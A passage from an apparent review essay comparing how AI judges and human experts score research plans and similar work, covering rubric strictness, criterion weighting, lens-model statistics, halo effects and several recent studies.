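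GPT-5 made the fewest errors, although about two in three were still false credits. By the same calculation, it matched the final marks on about 94 per cent of items. The average annotator matched them at about the same rate, because in each original disagreement one of the two annotators had given a mark that differed from the final one. The comparison slightly favours the annotators, because their own marks helped to decide the final ones.

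The leniency is surprising because the prompt called for "strict interpretation". Under its instructions, the AI judge should answer yes only if the plan clearly and explicitly addressed the item, and no if the plan was vague or merely implied the answer. Evidently, these instructions did not make every model apply the same threshold as the annotators.

Even carefully worded items leave room for judgment. In a rubric for a study of jailbreaks, one item requires the plan to analyse how harder tasks affect the accuracy lost through jailbreaking. The plan proposes an optional test of whether jailbreaks do more damage to multi-step reasoning. The AI judge gave no credit, but a judge who considers multi-step problems hard could reasonably have given it.

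*Idea2Plan* reduces some of this uncertainty by instructing the model that writes the rubric to avoid undefined terms and to split a question about two things into two questions. If the question isn't split and a plan does only one of the two things, each judge has to decide whether that is enough.

### Strict grading in the AI co-scientist study

In the study by Goel and colleagues, the human experts were more lenient than AI judges. They generally gave credit if a plan addressed an item, even imperfectly. They credited 73.8 per cent of the items in plans from the original model and 79.8 per cent in plans from the trained one.

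The AI judges applied a much stricter condition, because the relevant part of the plan had to satisfy all seven general guidelines. It had to meet every criterion in the item, give specific details, contain no serious overlooked flaw and justify its approach. It also had to avoid unnecessary cost, raise no ethical problem and fit the rest of the plan. If a passage had a 90 per cent chance of satisfying each guideline, and the chances were independent, it would satisfy all seven only 48 per cent of the time.

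Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model used as a judge, credited only 24.1 per cent of the rubric items in a set of reference plans, although the model that wrote the plans had seen the research paper and the rubric. Goel and colleagues found that the plans left out important details, so some of the low marking was justified. The experts marked different plans, so the gap between the judge's 24 per cent and the experts' 74 per cent does not measure how much stricter the judge was.

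In a separate check, three AI judges followed the same guidelines as the human experts. Agreement between the AI judges' majority verdict and the experts' consensus was better than chance but still low (kappa = 0.297), despite the shared guidelines. Kappa doesn't show which side was stricter.

A small model graded the plans during training. Telling it to list each plan's weaknesses before grading made it stricter and brought its grades closer to those of Claude Sonnet 4, another AI judge. This doesn't show that its grades moved closer to the experts'. If Claude Sonnet 4 was stricter than the experts, the change could have moved the small model's grades further from theirs.

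The difference in strictness affected the main comparison less, because both the experts and the AI judges scored the trained model's plans higher than the original model's.

### Why the two studies point in opposite directions

The most obvious explanation is that the two studies define credit differently. An AI judge in *Idea2Plan* had to decide whether the plan explicitly included an item, while one in the study by Goel and colleagues also had to decide whether the plan handled the item well enough to meet seven guidelines. The experts in Goel and colleagues' study seem to have used a standard closer to the one in *Idea2Plan*. On the item about ethical approval, for example, the AI judge could refuse credit because the plan doesn't justify its choice of committee, while an expert could give credit because the plan names one.

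The items also differ. Many in *Idea2Plan* require the plan to contain a recognisable element, such as a measure of accuracy or a citation to a certain kind of work. One item in the other study requires a system to handle a large number of tools without using many more resources. A plan can include a one-sentence claim that the system will do this, and judges then have to decide whether to believe it. The more an item depends on whether something will work, the more judges' thresholds can differ.

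The choice of model probably matters too. The judges in *Idea2Plan*, all from OpenAI, varied widely in leniency on the same material. Goel and colleagues included Claude Sonnet 4 in their panel of AI judges, alongside GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and used Claude Sonnet 4 alone to monitor training. In a study of teaching units described below, Claude Sonnet 4 was much stricter than two other models.

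The annotators also had different jobs. Those who tested the judges in *Idea2Plan* marked items, and a third person settled their disagreements. The experts in the other study compared two whole plans before marking any items, and gave the plans average scores of 7.3 and 7.9 out of 10. A good impression of a plan might have made them more willing to credit its parts, although neither study tested this.

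Arithmetic alone is also a reason to expect different results. Suppose an AI judge wrongly marks 10 per cent of the items the expert credits and 10 per cent of the items the expert doesn't, so it has no bias in either direction.

| Items the expert credits, out of 100 | False credits | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 44, as in *Idea2Plan* | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| 77, about the average in the AI co-scientist study | 2.3 | 7.7 |

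The same judge looks slightly lenient in the first case and clearly strict in the second, because generous experts leave few items that it could wrongly credit. This can't fully explain the leniency in *Idea2Plan*, where the AI judges also had higher error *rates* on the items that the annotators had refused to credit. But a count of errors alone is not enough to call a judge lenient.

The definition of credit is the most likely main cause, since it is the largest known difference and would shift the results in the direction observed. To test this, the same people and models could mark one set of plans twice, once for whether each item is present and once under the seven guidelines. If the AI judges were lenient the first time and strict the second, the definition would explain the reversal.

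### Accepting the reasons but not the score

An expert can also assess an AI judge's scores separately from its reasons. In *Judging the Judges*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro assess 12 science teaching units for American schools. The models scored each unit from 0 to 3 on each of nine items of an established rubric and gave reasons for each score. Two experts in science education then marked whether they agreed with the score and whether they agreed with the reasons.

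| Model | Average score it gave | Experts accepted the score | Experts accepted the reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.96 | 87.1% | 92.1% |
| GPT-4o | 2.81 | 84.3% | 84.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.18 | 37.0% | 81.6% |
| All three | 2.66 | 69.6% | 86.1% |

The experts accepted 86.1 per cent of the models' reasons but 69.6 per cent of their scores. Nearly all of that difference comes from Claude, and the two rates are practically the same for GPT-4o. The experts accepted Claude's reasons almost as often as GPT-4o's but rejected most of Claude's scores, which were lower on average than those of the other models. This pattern is consistent with a difference in scoring threshold.

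One lesson asked ten-year-olds to design a cup that would keep water warm. Claude gave it a 1 because it did not explicitly require pupils to explain why their designs worked. Gemini gave it a 3, citing the fact that pupils would study real temperature readings and revise their designs. Claude's standard was that the lesson must demand scientific reasoning, while Gemini's required only an opportunity for it. He and colleagues suggest that the models identified similar features but weighted them differently. A difference in threshold explains the scores at least as well, because the rubric has a separate score for each item.

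The experts sometimes differed in the same way. In another lesson, pupils built sculptures that balance on a point. One expert gave the lesson a 3 because pupils would predict, test and revise. The other gave it a 1 because nothing prompted pupils to use ideas such as force, and worried that the lesson could become an arts-and-crafts exercise. Agreement between the two experts, measured by kappa, ranged from about 0.29 for physical science to 0.49 for earth science. Claude's high threshold was unusual among the three models, but at least one expert sometimes applied a similar one.

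Gemini's 87 per cent is less impressive than it looks. He and colleagues deliberately chose units known to be good, and Gemini gave nearly everything the top mark, with an average of 2.96 out of 3. A judge that always answered 3 would have done about as well. The study can't show whether Gemini would give a poor unit a lower score.

The experts also saw the models' output before they responded, so they may have accepted scores they would not have given on their own. Reasons are probably easier to accept than scores, because a paragraph of mostly correct observations can seem right as a whole, while an expert who would have given a 3 will see a 2 as wrong.

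### Naming an error and still giving credit

The clearest examples of AI judges finding a fault but barely penalising it come from mathematics, where faults are easier to establish. These examples illustrate the mechanism but don't show how common it is with plans. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave AI judges 224 answers written by pupils in high-school exams and a reference solution showing how many points each step was worth.

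One pupil made an algebraic mistake near the start of a 14-point question and did the rest of the work on the wrong function. Google's Gemini 3 Pro identified the exact line and labelled it a "Major Error", but awarded 11 points, while the expert awarded 2. Gemini gave credit for later steps that followed logically from the mistake, but the expert considered those steps worthless because of it. In another case, Gemini deducted one point because a pupil had checked a pattern for only the first few terms instead of proving it. It also flagged an error in the final sum. Gemini awarded 10 points in total, and the expert awarded 5.

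In a third answer, the pupil reached the correct area of a triangle but skipped several steps. Gemini awarded all 14 points on the grounds that the pupil must have done the missing algebra, while the expert awarded 9 for the work on the page.

Mao and colleagues sorted the 64 answers on which Gemini and the expert differed by at least two points by the main issue behind the difference. In 26 the issue was how heavily to penalise an error, in 20 a gap in the logic, and in 18 missing steps or unusual presentation. When a second person marked 50 of the answers using the same scoring guide, the two human scores were identical 82 per cent of the time and never differed by two points or more. Gemini matched the expert exactly on only 37.7 per cent of answers and differed by at least two points on 28.7 per cent.

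An early mistake in a plan can also affect the steps that follow. If the charity's trial can't get ethical approval in four weeks, it can't recruit clinics in the fifth, and every later date is wrong. One judge might take a point off the approval stage and still give full marks to the recruitment schedule because it makes sense on its own. The doctor might conclude that the whole timetable has failed.

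Part of Gemini's leniency may come from its prompt, which included instructions to award partial credit and to focus on understanding rather than presentation. The prompt also included a stricter rule that points accumulate only while all the steps so far are correct. A judge that follows the first two instructions more closely than the stricter rule will score answers with an early mistake generously.

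When Mao and colleagues told Gemini to verify each step before scoring, the share of answers it scored at least two points off rose from 28.7 to 34.8 per cent. This fits the idea that detecting errors was not the main problem, but the new prompt also told Gemini to check whether later steps were consistent with the first error, which may have encouraged it to give those steps credit. Showing Gemini one high-scoring and one low-scoring answer to the same question reduced the share only slightly, from 28.7 to 26.0 per cent.

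The same judges were more accurate on answers written by AI models than on those written by pupils. Gemini's mean squared difference from the expert's scores was 1.24 on the AI answers and 2.96 on the pupils'. AI models wrote the plans in both *Idea2Plan* and the study by Goel and colleagues. If the pattern in these mathematics answers also holds for plans, AI judges may agree less with experts on plans that people write.

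### Item marks as a diagnosis and as a grade

A rubric can show which items two judges disagree on, but adding up the items may still not give a good overall score. Suppose the vaccination plan meets nine of ten items and fails only the one about time for ethical approval. It scores 90 per cent, but the doctor gives it 2 out of 5 because she thinks the trial can't start. An AI judge that wrongly credited the approval item would give the plan 100 per cent. Correcting that mistake would make its item marks match the doctor's, but the total would still be far from her score, because a list of items doesn't show how much each fault matters to the whole plan.

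Changing the rubric to make marking more reliable can also change the grade. Splitting one of ten equally weighted items into two clearer ones raises its subject's share of the score from a tenth to two elevenths, even if nobody thinks the subject has become more important. The number of items also affects their weight in *Idea2Plan*, where each of the five sections counts for a fifth of a plan's score. An item in a section of four is worth 5 per cent of the total, while an item in a section of twelve is worth less than 2 per cent.

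Scores on individual rubric items can help diagnose a problem even when the total is misleading. While Goel and colleagues were training their model, the small model grading its plans gave them higher and higher marks. They also had Claude Sonnet 4 mark the plans, and compared the two sets of marks guideline by guideline. After about 120 steps of training, Claude's overall marks stopped keeping up with the small model's. The two judges disagreed in particular about whether the plans avoided unnecessary cost and effort. The small model's marks for this rose while Claude's fell.

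The human experts later confirmed the weakness that the stricter AI judge had found, which did not show in the training score. They preferred the trained model's plans overall in 70 per cent of comparisons, but in only 36.4 per cent on feasibility, which the study defined as having fewer unnecessary steps and less needless complexity.

A foundation could use its own item marks in the same way. It would look for the items with the most false credits or false refusals, read the disputed passages, and reword an item if the doctor and the AI judge were applying different thresholds. It would then need to test the new wording on fresh plans, since an item reworded to settle nine disputes will do well on those nine. If the doctor and the AI judge agreed on every item but still gave the plans different overall scores, further rewording would not help, and the foundation would have to look at how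 each of them combines the items into an overall score.

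## How judges weigh the criteria of a plan

Different weights can change which of two plans a judge prefers, as well as how high each one scores. In an invented example, a foundation can pay for only one of two vaccination plans. The foundation's doctor and an AI judge rate both plans from 1 to 5 on three criteria, and they agree on every rating.

| | Benefit | Feasibility | Detail | Overall score, doctor's weights | Overall score, AI judge's weights |
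|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| Plan B | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.7 | 3.4 |

The doctor gives benefit a weight of 0.3, feasibility 0.6 and detail 0.1, so her overall score for plan A is 0.3 × 5 + 0.6 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 3.0. The AI judge weights the same criteria 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, so its score for plan A is 4.1. She would fund plan B and the AI judge would fund plan A.

Different ratings can cause the same disagreement. Suppose the AI judge uses the doctor's weights but rates plan A's feasibility 4 instead of 2, because it has no information on how rarely the ethics committee meets. Plan A then scores 4.2 and beats plan B's 3.7. Giving the AI judge that information would settle this disagreement but not the first one, where the AI judge already rates plan A's feasibility as low as the doctor does.

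The next table shows how far plan A is ahead of plan B under each combination of rating and weights.

| | Doctor's weights | AI judge's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A's feasibility rated 2 | −0.7 | +0.7 |
| Plan A's feasibility rated 4 | +0.5 | +0.9 |

If the AI judge differs from the doctor in both its rating and its weights, plan A's lead moves from −0.7 to +0.9, a change of 1.6 points. How much of this change is due to each cause depends on which is changed first. Changing the rating first adds 1.2 points and then changing the weights adds 0.4, but changing the weights first adds 1.4 and then changing the rating adds only 0.2. The rating matters more under the doctor's weights because she gives feasibility more weight. A study that reports how much of a disagreement comes from weights should therefore give the result for both orders.

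### Recovering weights from scores

A researcher can estimate a judge's unwritten weights from enough overall scores. If the doctor gives one plan 3.0 and gives 3.6 to another that she rates one point higher on feasibility and the same on everything else, her weight for feasibility is 0.6. Real plans rarely differ in only one respect. Researchers therefore use multiple regression, which finds the weights that best reproduce a judge's overall scores across many plans:

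overall score = b₀ + b₁ × benefit + b₂ × feasibility + b₃ × detail + residual

The residual is the part of the score that the formula does not predict. Regression finds the values of b that minimize the sum of the squared residuals. The constant b₀ reflects general strictness, so a judge who takes a point off every plan has a lower b₀ but the same weights. When judges choose between two plans, a related method, logistic regression, predicts the probability of each choice from the differences in ratings.

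Psychologists call this approach judgment analysis or policy capturing, and they have used it on people since the 1950s. *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018) describes a typical study, in which 81 British judges made bail decisions on 41 hypothetical cases. The cases varied in nine features, such as the seriousness of the offence. Seven cases were repeats, which showed whether a judge would make the same decision twice. The researchers left another seven out of the regression to test whether the formula could predict decisions it had not been fitted to.

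That test matters because a regression with many criteria will also fit chance patterns in the data. In an early success, the psychologist Hammond fitted formulas to clinicians' estimates of the intelligence of 39 patients, then used them to predict the same clinicians' estimates for 39 others. The median correlation between predictions and estimates was 0.85. Dhami and Mumpower also note that fitted formulas typically contain only about three criteria, even when the judges had more information. A foundation that supplies a ten-item rubric shouldn't assume that all ten items affect its experts' overall scores.

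How much a criterion affects the overall score depends on the spread of its ratings as well as its weight. If every plan gets a 4 for detail, detail can't affect which plan wins, whatever its weight. Many studies therefore report standardised weights, which show how many standard deviations the overall score changes when a rating changes by one standard deviation.

For plans, researchers also have to choose whose ratings go into the regression. If they use each judge's own ratings, the weights show how that judge combines them into an overall score. If they use one set of ratings for both judges, such as a panel's averages, the formulas are easier to compare, but differences in ratings can look like differences in weight. For example, if an AI judge gives feasibility a lot of weight but assesses it badly, its overall scores will hardly follow the panel's feasibility ratings, and the regression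 will assign feasibility a low weight. Running the regression both ways would reveal the problem.

### The lens model equation for two judges

The equation judgment analysts use to compare two judges comes from the lens model, which Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025) explain in *Brunswik's Lens Model*. The psychologist Egon Brunswik, developing an idea of his colleague Fritz Heider, compared judgment to looking at an object through a lens. For example, a person can't observe tomorrow's weather directly and has to infer it from imperfect cues, such as today's temperature. The model describes how well each cue indicates the truth and how much the person relies on it. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) makes the same comparison for language models that imitate survey respondents, between how strongly a personal attribute relates to real people's answers and how strongly it shapes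 the model's.

When nobody knows the truth, a second judge can take its place. Dhami and Mumpower give an example from the 1950s, when Hammond compared the formulas of a medic and a psychologist who had both judged how patients would respond to anaesthesia. For two judges who score the same plans, the equation is

r = G·R₁·R₂ + C·√(1 − R₁²)·√(1 − R₂²)

and its terms have the following meanings.

- r is the correlation between the two judges' overall scores.
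- R₁ is the correlation between the first judge's actual scores and the scores that her fitted formula predicts. R₂ is the same for the second judge.
- G is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. It is 1 if the judges have the same weights.
- C is the correlation between the two sets of residuals.

The equation is exact if both regressions use the same criterion ratings. Each judge's score is a prediction plus a residual. Least squares makes each judge's residuals uncorrelated with the ratings, and so with both judges' predictions. The covariance of the two judges' scores is therefore the covariance of their predictions plus the covariance of their residuals. For each judge, the standard deviation of the predictions is R times that of the scores, and the standard deviation of the residuals is √(1 − R²) times that of the scores. Dividing both covariances by the product of the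 standard deviations of the two judges' scores gives the equation.

Suppose R₁ is 0.9 for the AI judge and R₂ is 0.7 for the doctor, with G at 0.6 and C at 0.1.

r = 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.436 × 0.714 = 0.378 + 0.031 ≈ 0.41

If the doctor and the AI judge had identical weights, G would be 1 and r would rise to about 0.66, but no further, because the doctor's scores follow her own formula only loosely. If their weights stayed different but she became as predictable as the AI judge, r would rise only to about 0.51. The difference in weights matters more in this example, but it could matter less with other values.

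A value of 0.7 is realistic for an expert. *"Noise" and Social Judgment Theory* (Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth, 2021) reports a study of 16 insurance managers who assessed job applicants' files. When the researchers tested each manager's formula on files they had kept back, R ranged from 0.45 to 0.70. R for the managers' average scores was 0.74. A foundation that wants to know what its experts collectively value should therefore get a clearer answer from the panel's average scores than from one member's scores.

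A consistent judge can still have a low R. The doctor might reject any plan with a feasibility of 1, however great its benefit, and a formula that adds up weighted ratings can't represent that rule. Or she might care about something that isn't on the list, such as whether the clinics could keep the reminders going. If the AI judge shares her unlisted concern, C will be above zero. Giving each judge some plans twice, as the bail researchers did, shows whether the judge is erratic or is consistently using a rule or criterion that the formula lacks.

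Doherty and colleagues wrote in response to *Noise*, a book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein that treats most variation between judges as an error to reduce. They object that stable differences in weights often reflect honest differences of opinion and deserve examination. The lens model equation separates these differences from inconsistency, so the two can be handled differently. If the doctor's R is low because she is erratic, averaging several of her scores will help. If G is low, the foundation has to decide how much feasibility should matter, and averaging will only hide that decision.

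### Importance and novelty in TASTE

TASTE gives some evidence about how AI judges weigh the criteria for research proposals. Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair they preferred overall and, in separate queries, which was more important, more tractable and more novel. Importance meant how much the results would matter for making advanced AI safer, tractability meant how likely a competent team of two was to finish within the programme's limits, and novelty meant how new the proposal was relative to existing work. Baig and colleagues then correlated each model's answers on these criteria with its own overall preferences and with the gold labels, which record the researchers' confident choices.

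| Model's rating of | Correlation with the model's own preferences | Correlation with the researchers' choices |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | 0.56 to 0.83 | 0.07 to 0.23 |
| Tractability | −0.44 to −0.28 | −0.42 to −0.29 |
| Novelty | −0.22 to 0.12 | 0.36 to 0.51 |

The models tended to prefer whichever proposal they had rated as more important, but those ratings barely correlated with the researchers' choices. With 92 pairs, a correlation near zero has a margin of error of about ±0.2, or more if the same proposals appear in more than one pair. Most of the correlations between 0.07 and 0.23 could therefore be due to chance.

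Because the researchers did not rate importance separately, this mismatch does not show that they care little about it. They may have weighted it heavily but disagreed with the models about which proposals were important. A model might also rate a proposal as more important because it already prefers that proposal overall.

The result for novelty is better evidence of a difference in weights. The models' novelty ratings correlated with the researchers' choices but hardly at all with the models' own. So the models could detect something that the researchers seemed to reward, but they didn't use it in their own choices. For comparison, a judge that picks the right proposal in 60 per cent of pairs, as the best model did, has a correlation of only about 0.2 with the right answers if the right proposal is equally often first and second. Choosing the proposal that a model had rated as more novel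 might have matched the researchers more often than asking for the model's preference. Baig and colleagues don't report testing this rule. A test would need new proposals and more researchers, because the correlation may partly reflect the taste of the one researcher who supplied so many of the gold labels.

Tractability has a negative correlation in both columns. Baig and colleagues put these correlations at roughly −0.2, but the values in their chart are all stronger. The easiest proposals may also have been the least ambitious or the least novel, which is a likelier explanation than researchers disliking projects for being easy to finish. A correlation with one criterion at a time can't separate these qualities, but a regression with all three ratings could, at least in part.

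### AI judges that agree on attributes and choose different winners

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, separates how judges rate an answer on each attribute from how much weight they give that attribute. It uses answers to general questions rather than plans, and mostly compares AI judges with one another. The study collected 50,013 pairs of answers and had 21 AI judges choose the better answer in each. In separate queries, the judges also compared the answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity and correctness, with the answers shown in both orders. In one pair, about home workouts, 19 judges split 11 to 8 over which answer was better. All 19 found the second answer more specific, and the 18 that gave a consistent verdict on insight all found the first more insightful.

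Cao and colleagues selected 11,524 pairs on which the judges were divided. On these pairs, any two judges agreed on the winner 49.8 per cent of the time, but on the attributes 84.3 per cent of the time. Agreement on the winner was low largely because the researchers kept a pair only if at least a third of the definite verdicts went to the less popular answer, which prevents agreement from rising much above 56 per cent. In the full collection, agreement was 74.0 per cent on the winner and 88.2 per cent on the attributes, a gap of 14 points instead of 35.

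Judges also disagreed more than average on some of the more important of the 87 attributes. When two judges chose different winners, they agreed on which answer was more harmful in 91.5 per cent of comparisons. They agreed in only 68.4 per cent on strategy quality, 66.0 per cent on whether the final answer was correct and 64.2 per cent on factual accuracy, where chance would give 50. Feasibility is probably more like strategy quality than harmfulness, so judges of plans may disagree about ratings more than the average suggests.

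Other results in the study are stronger evidence that judges weight the criteria differently. When two judges both gave definite verdicts on at least 20 attributes and agreed on all of them, they still chose different winners 14.5 per cent of the time. Cao and colleagues also fitted weights to each judge's choices by logistic regression. Weights from two halves of the same judge's data matched closely, with reliabilities of at least 0.91, while the average correlation between different judges' weights was 0.61. The correlation was still only 0.58 when the researchers used the same attribute verdicts for every judge, so the differences in weights didn't depend on judges reaching different verdicts.

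People showed a similar pattern in a small test of 21 hand-picked, disputed cases. Seven raters agreed on the winner in 57.6 per cent of comparisons and on attributes in 92.8 per cent.

Cao and colleagues then kept each AI judge's verdicts on the attributes and fitted new weights to reference labels, which came from people, other AI systems or benchmarks. Average agreement with the labels on new pairs rose from 66.5 to 72.0 per cent, and all 21 judges improved. The gain was about four points without one of the 17 data sources, where clear differences in style made the labels easy to predict. A rubric that names a criterion still leaves its weight up to the judge. For three of four judges, naming the six most important attributes in a rubric worked less well than fitting weights to the same six, and for the fourth it worked about equally well.

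The right weights also depended on the source of the labels. Longer answers tended to win in one dataset and lose in another. A foundation could use the same method to bring an AI judge's scores closer to those of its own experts, but using another foundation's weights might move them further apart.

### Rubrics that leave the trade-off open

Some rubrics don't specify what to do when their criteria conflict. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two answers to a question about how to get to campus. The first offers walking and the bus and compares their costs. The second recommends one option in a few words.

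| Criterion | First answer | Second answer | Weights, version 1 | Weights, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions cost | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| **First answer's score** | | | **0.70** | **0.30** |
| **Second answer's score** | | | **0.30** | **0.70** |

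Both sets of weights are consistent with the rubric, so the rubric doesn't determine a winner. A judge that names one anyway has added its own value judgment. If the judge doesn't declare this addition, Pan and colleagues call it *silent value completion*. The term refers only to a verdict that the rubric doesn't support, not to what happened inside the model.

One test gave AI judges pairs of answers to simple tasks, such as comparing two numbers, along with the correct marks for each answer on five yes/no criteria. The judges were told to pick an answer only if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each answer was better on something, they had to declare the conflict undetermined, and they were specifically banned from counting which answer won on more criteria. Six models without step-by-step reasoning handled every clear case correctly, but they named a winner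 in between 9 and 81 per cent of the 1,345 conflicts, depending on the model. In all 577 instances where a model chose the same answer in both orders of presentation, it chose the one that won on more criteria, as the banned counting method would have.

Models that reasoned before answering broke the rule in only two of 9,720 judgments when they received the marks. But reasoning can't supply a trade-off that the rubric leaves out. Pan and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol the text of the answers but no rule for conflicts. In 29.8 per cent of 400 conflicts, it named a winner without stating the assumption behind its choice.

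A foundation can avoid this without fixing exact weights. Plan A is two points ahead of plan B on benefit, two behind on feasibility and one behind on detail. It wins only if the weight for benefit is greater than the weight for feasibility plus half the weight for detail. If the foundation declares that feasibility counts at least as much as benefit, and that detail counts for something, plan B wins whatever the exact weights are. More generally, Pan and colleagues recommend that an evaluator first identify the comparisons that the stated rules settle, then record any further assumption it uses to settle more. On one dataset, partial statements about weights let them decide an extra 2.5 per cent of comparisons. These verdicts disagreed with the human rater's 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 0.9 per cent for comparisons that needed no trade-off.

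Pan and colleagues also found that differences in ratings can matter a great deal even when the weights make no difference. They used MultiPref, a dataset in which people scored answers on several criteria and also named an overall favourite. As before, an answer won only if it was no worse on any criterion, so any positive weights would have given the same winner. When the researchers used a rater's own criterion scores, the result contradicted her overall choice in 0.6 per cent of 2,707 comparisons. When they used the average of other people's scores, the figure was 28.8 per cent. Using one other person's scores instead of an average produced nearly the same increase.

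This limits how far the high agreement on attributes in JudgeProfile applies to human raters. An AI judge could learn the doctor's weights perfectly and still disagree with her often if it used someone else's ratings. But the contrast between 0.6 and 28.8 per cent may exaggerate how differently people see the answers. A rater who already prefers one answer may score it higher on every criterion, and her scores would then match her choice regardless of what she had noticed about each one.

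### Criteria that merge into one impression

The *halo effect* is the tendency for a general impression to influence ratings of separate qualities. If the doctor likes a plan's central idea, she may rate its timetable as more feasible than she otherwise would. Laverghetta, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) report in *How do Humans and Language Models Reason About Creativity?* that AI judges can show a stronger halo effect than humans. They studied short solutions to scientific and engineering problems, such as how to increase the use of renewable energy. These solutions are much simpler than plans.

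The 72 human raters, all with degrees in science or engineering, scored each solution for originality and then for three aspects of originality: how clever, uncommon and remote from everyday ideas the solution was. Before scoring, about half of them saw three example solutions to the same problem, with scores of 1, 3 and 5. Two small models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, rated the same solutions with and without the examples.

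Correlations among the human raters' four scores ranged from 0.45 to 0.67, so people treated the three aspects as related but distinct. The models' scores were more strongly correlated even without examples. With examples, the correlations between originality and the separate aspects reached 0.99. At that level, the cleverness and remoteness ratings add almost no information to the originality score.

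The examples also made the models more accurate. The correlation between their originality scores and those of an earlier panel of trained raters rose from 0.60 and 0.67 to 0.74 and 0.76. The human raters' correlations with the panel were only 0.44 and 0.47. A foundation that checked only overall scores would conclude that examples had improved its AI judge, and miss that the judge's criterion ratings had become nearly useless for explaining those scores. The same risk applies to the judges that Hirota and colleagues personalised with examples of an expert's scores.

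The models may have merged the criteria partly because they gave all four ratings under one set of instructions. Baig and colleagues queried each attribute separately, as did Cao and colleagues. This prevents a model from copying a number it has just written, but the same general impression can still affect every answer. Newer models may also distinguish the criteria better.

The examples weakened the link between remoteness and originality for the human raters. Laverghetta and colleagues suggest that people without examples had to search their memories for comparisons, which drew their attention to how unusual a solution was. If so, a judge's apparent weights depend partly on what the judge has just seen, so a foundation comparing an expert with an AI judge should show both the same examples.

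### Choosing plans that reveal the weights

If a judge always gives a plan the same rating for benefit, feasibility and detail, a regression can't recover the judge's weights, because weights of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 produce the same overall score as 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. If the ratings are correlated but not identical, the weights can be estimated, but doing so takes more plans. With two criteria whose ratings have a correlation of 0.6, estimating a weight with a given precision takes about 1.6 times as many plans as it would if the ratings were uncorrelated. At a correlation of 0.99, it takes about 50 times as many.

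Correlated criteria also make two judges look more alike than they are. Dhami and Mumpower point out that G can be high even when the weights behind the two formulas differ. If the most beneficial plans in a batch are also the most feasible, the doctor and the AI judge will rank them in much the same order. The difference in their weights will appear only with a pair like plans A and B, where the criteria conflict.

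The number of plans also limits how reliably a judge's weights can be estimated. A formula with three weights and a constant can usually fit four plans perfectly, even if the judge scored them at random. Studies of human judgment have used 25 possible labour contracts that differed on four issues, and 160 job offers with 19 attributes. In JudgeProfile, the benefit of fitting new weights levelled off after 128 to 256 labelled pairs from each of the three sources that Cao and colleagues examined. TASTE has enough pairs to estimate a rough correlation, but too few to estimate reliable weights for each of its researchers.

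Even a precise weight describes a judge's choices without proving what caused them. For example, detailed plans tend to be longer, so an AI judge that responds only to length will appear to reward detail. Kaufmann and colleagues add that when a judge does more than add up the criteria, the importance of any single criterion may be difficult or impossible to assess. The doctor who rejects every plan with a feasibility of 1 gives feasibility overwhelming weight at the bottom of the scale and perhaps very little between 4 and 5, so an average weight would misdescribe her judgments at both ends.

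Researchers can avoid some of these problems by inventing cases in which the criteria vary independently, but such cases are less realistic. Brunswik argued that the cases in an experiment should statistically resemble the situations to which the results will apply, and a judge may react oddly to a plan with a superb budget and an absurd timetable. As a compromise, researchers can take real plans and change one feature at a time.

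For instance, the foundation could give both judges the vaccination plan twice, once with four weeks for ethical approval and once with four months, and ask for criterion ratings and overall scores separately. Suppose the doctor's overall score rises from 2 to 4 and the AI judge's stays at 4. If the AI judge's feasibility rating also stays the same, it has failed to detect that the extra time makes the plan more feasible. If its feasibility rating rises, it has detected the improvement but given it little or no weight in the overall score.

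## Features that AI judges reward and experts discount

An AI judge and an expert can also disagree about whether a feature of a plan is a merit. Suppose the vaccination plan opens with a paragraph saying that the trial depends on parents owning phones, reading their messages and trusting the clinic. The AI judge may give credit for stating these assumptions, while the doctor may regard the paragraph as padding because she already knew them.

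Some differences between AI and expert scores are errors, such as when a judge gives a plan a better score because it read that plan second. Others are preferences. A foundation could have good reasons to want assumptions in writing, even if its own doctor finds them obvious.

### Explicit assumptions and new information

*Who Prefers Structured Reasoning?*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR, tested a difference of this kind using syntheses, which draw together what a set of documents contains. Like plans, syntheses have no answer key. A language model analysed 758 documents from machine learning, hand surgery and defence policy. It used either a single prompt or a pipeline with a structured prompt for each of four operations: uncovering unstated assumptions, detecting what the documents left out, finding patterns across them and challenging the conclusions.

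AI judges built on three different models all scored the pipeline's syntheses higher.

| AI judge | Pipeline's lead over the single prompt |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.6% to 32.0% |
| Codex (GPT-5.2) | 9.4% to 25.3% |
| GLM-5 | 7.6% to 26.9% |

Four experts judged the syntheses without knowing which method had produced them. Two preferred the single-prompt syntheses because they were more concrete and more careful with facts. One preferred the pipeline's syntheses for their deeper inferences, and one found no meaningful difference.

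The pipeline did best with the AI judges on surfacing assumptions. The two experts who preferred the single prompt thought this part stated what everyone in the field already knows. The paper's explanation is that AI judges reward a text for making the implicit explicit, while practitioners value information that is new to them. Most of what a field's documents leave unsaid is what its members take for granted, so a model that states it will tell an expert little.

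The scoring criteria included stating assumptions explicitly, and the pipeline had a prompt for that, so the criteria could have caused the AI judges' preference. To check, the researchers removed the criteria and asked models from two families to choose the better synthesis. The models chose the pipeline's 96.2 per cent of the time. So the criteria were not the only cause, but the result doesn't show that the models preferred the pipeline's work for its explicitness. Work assembled from four analyses may also be longer or more visibly organised, and AI judges tend to reward both.

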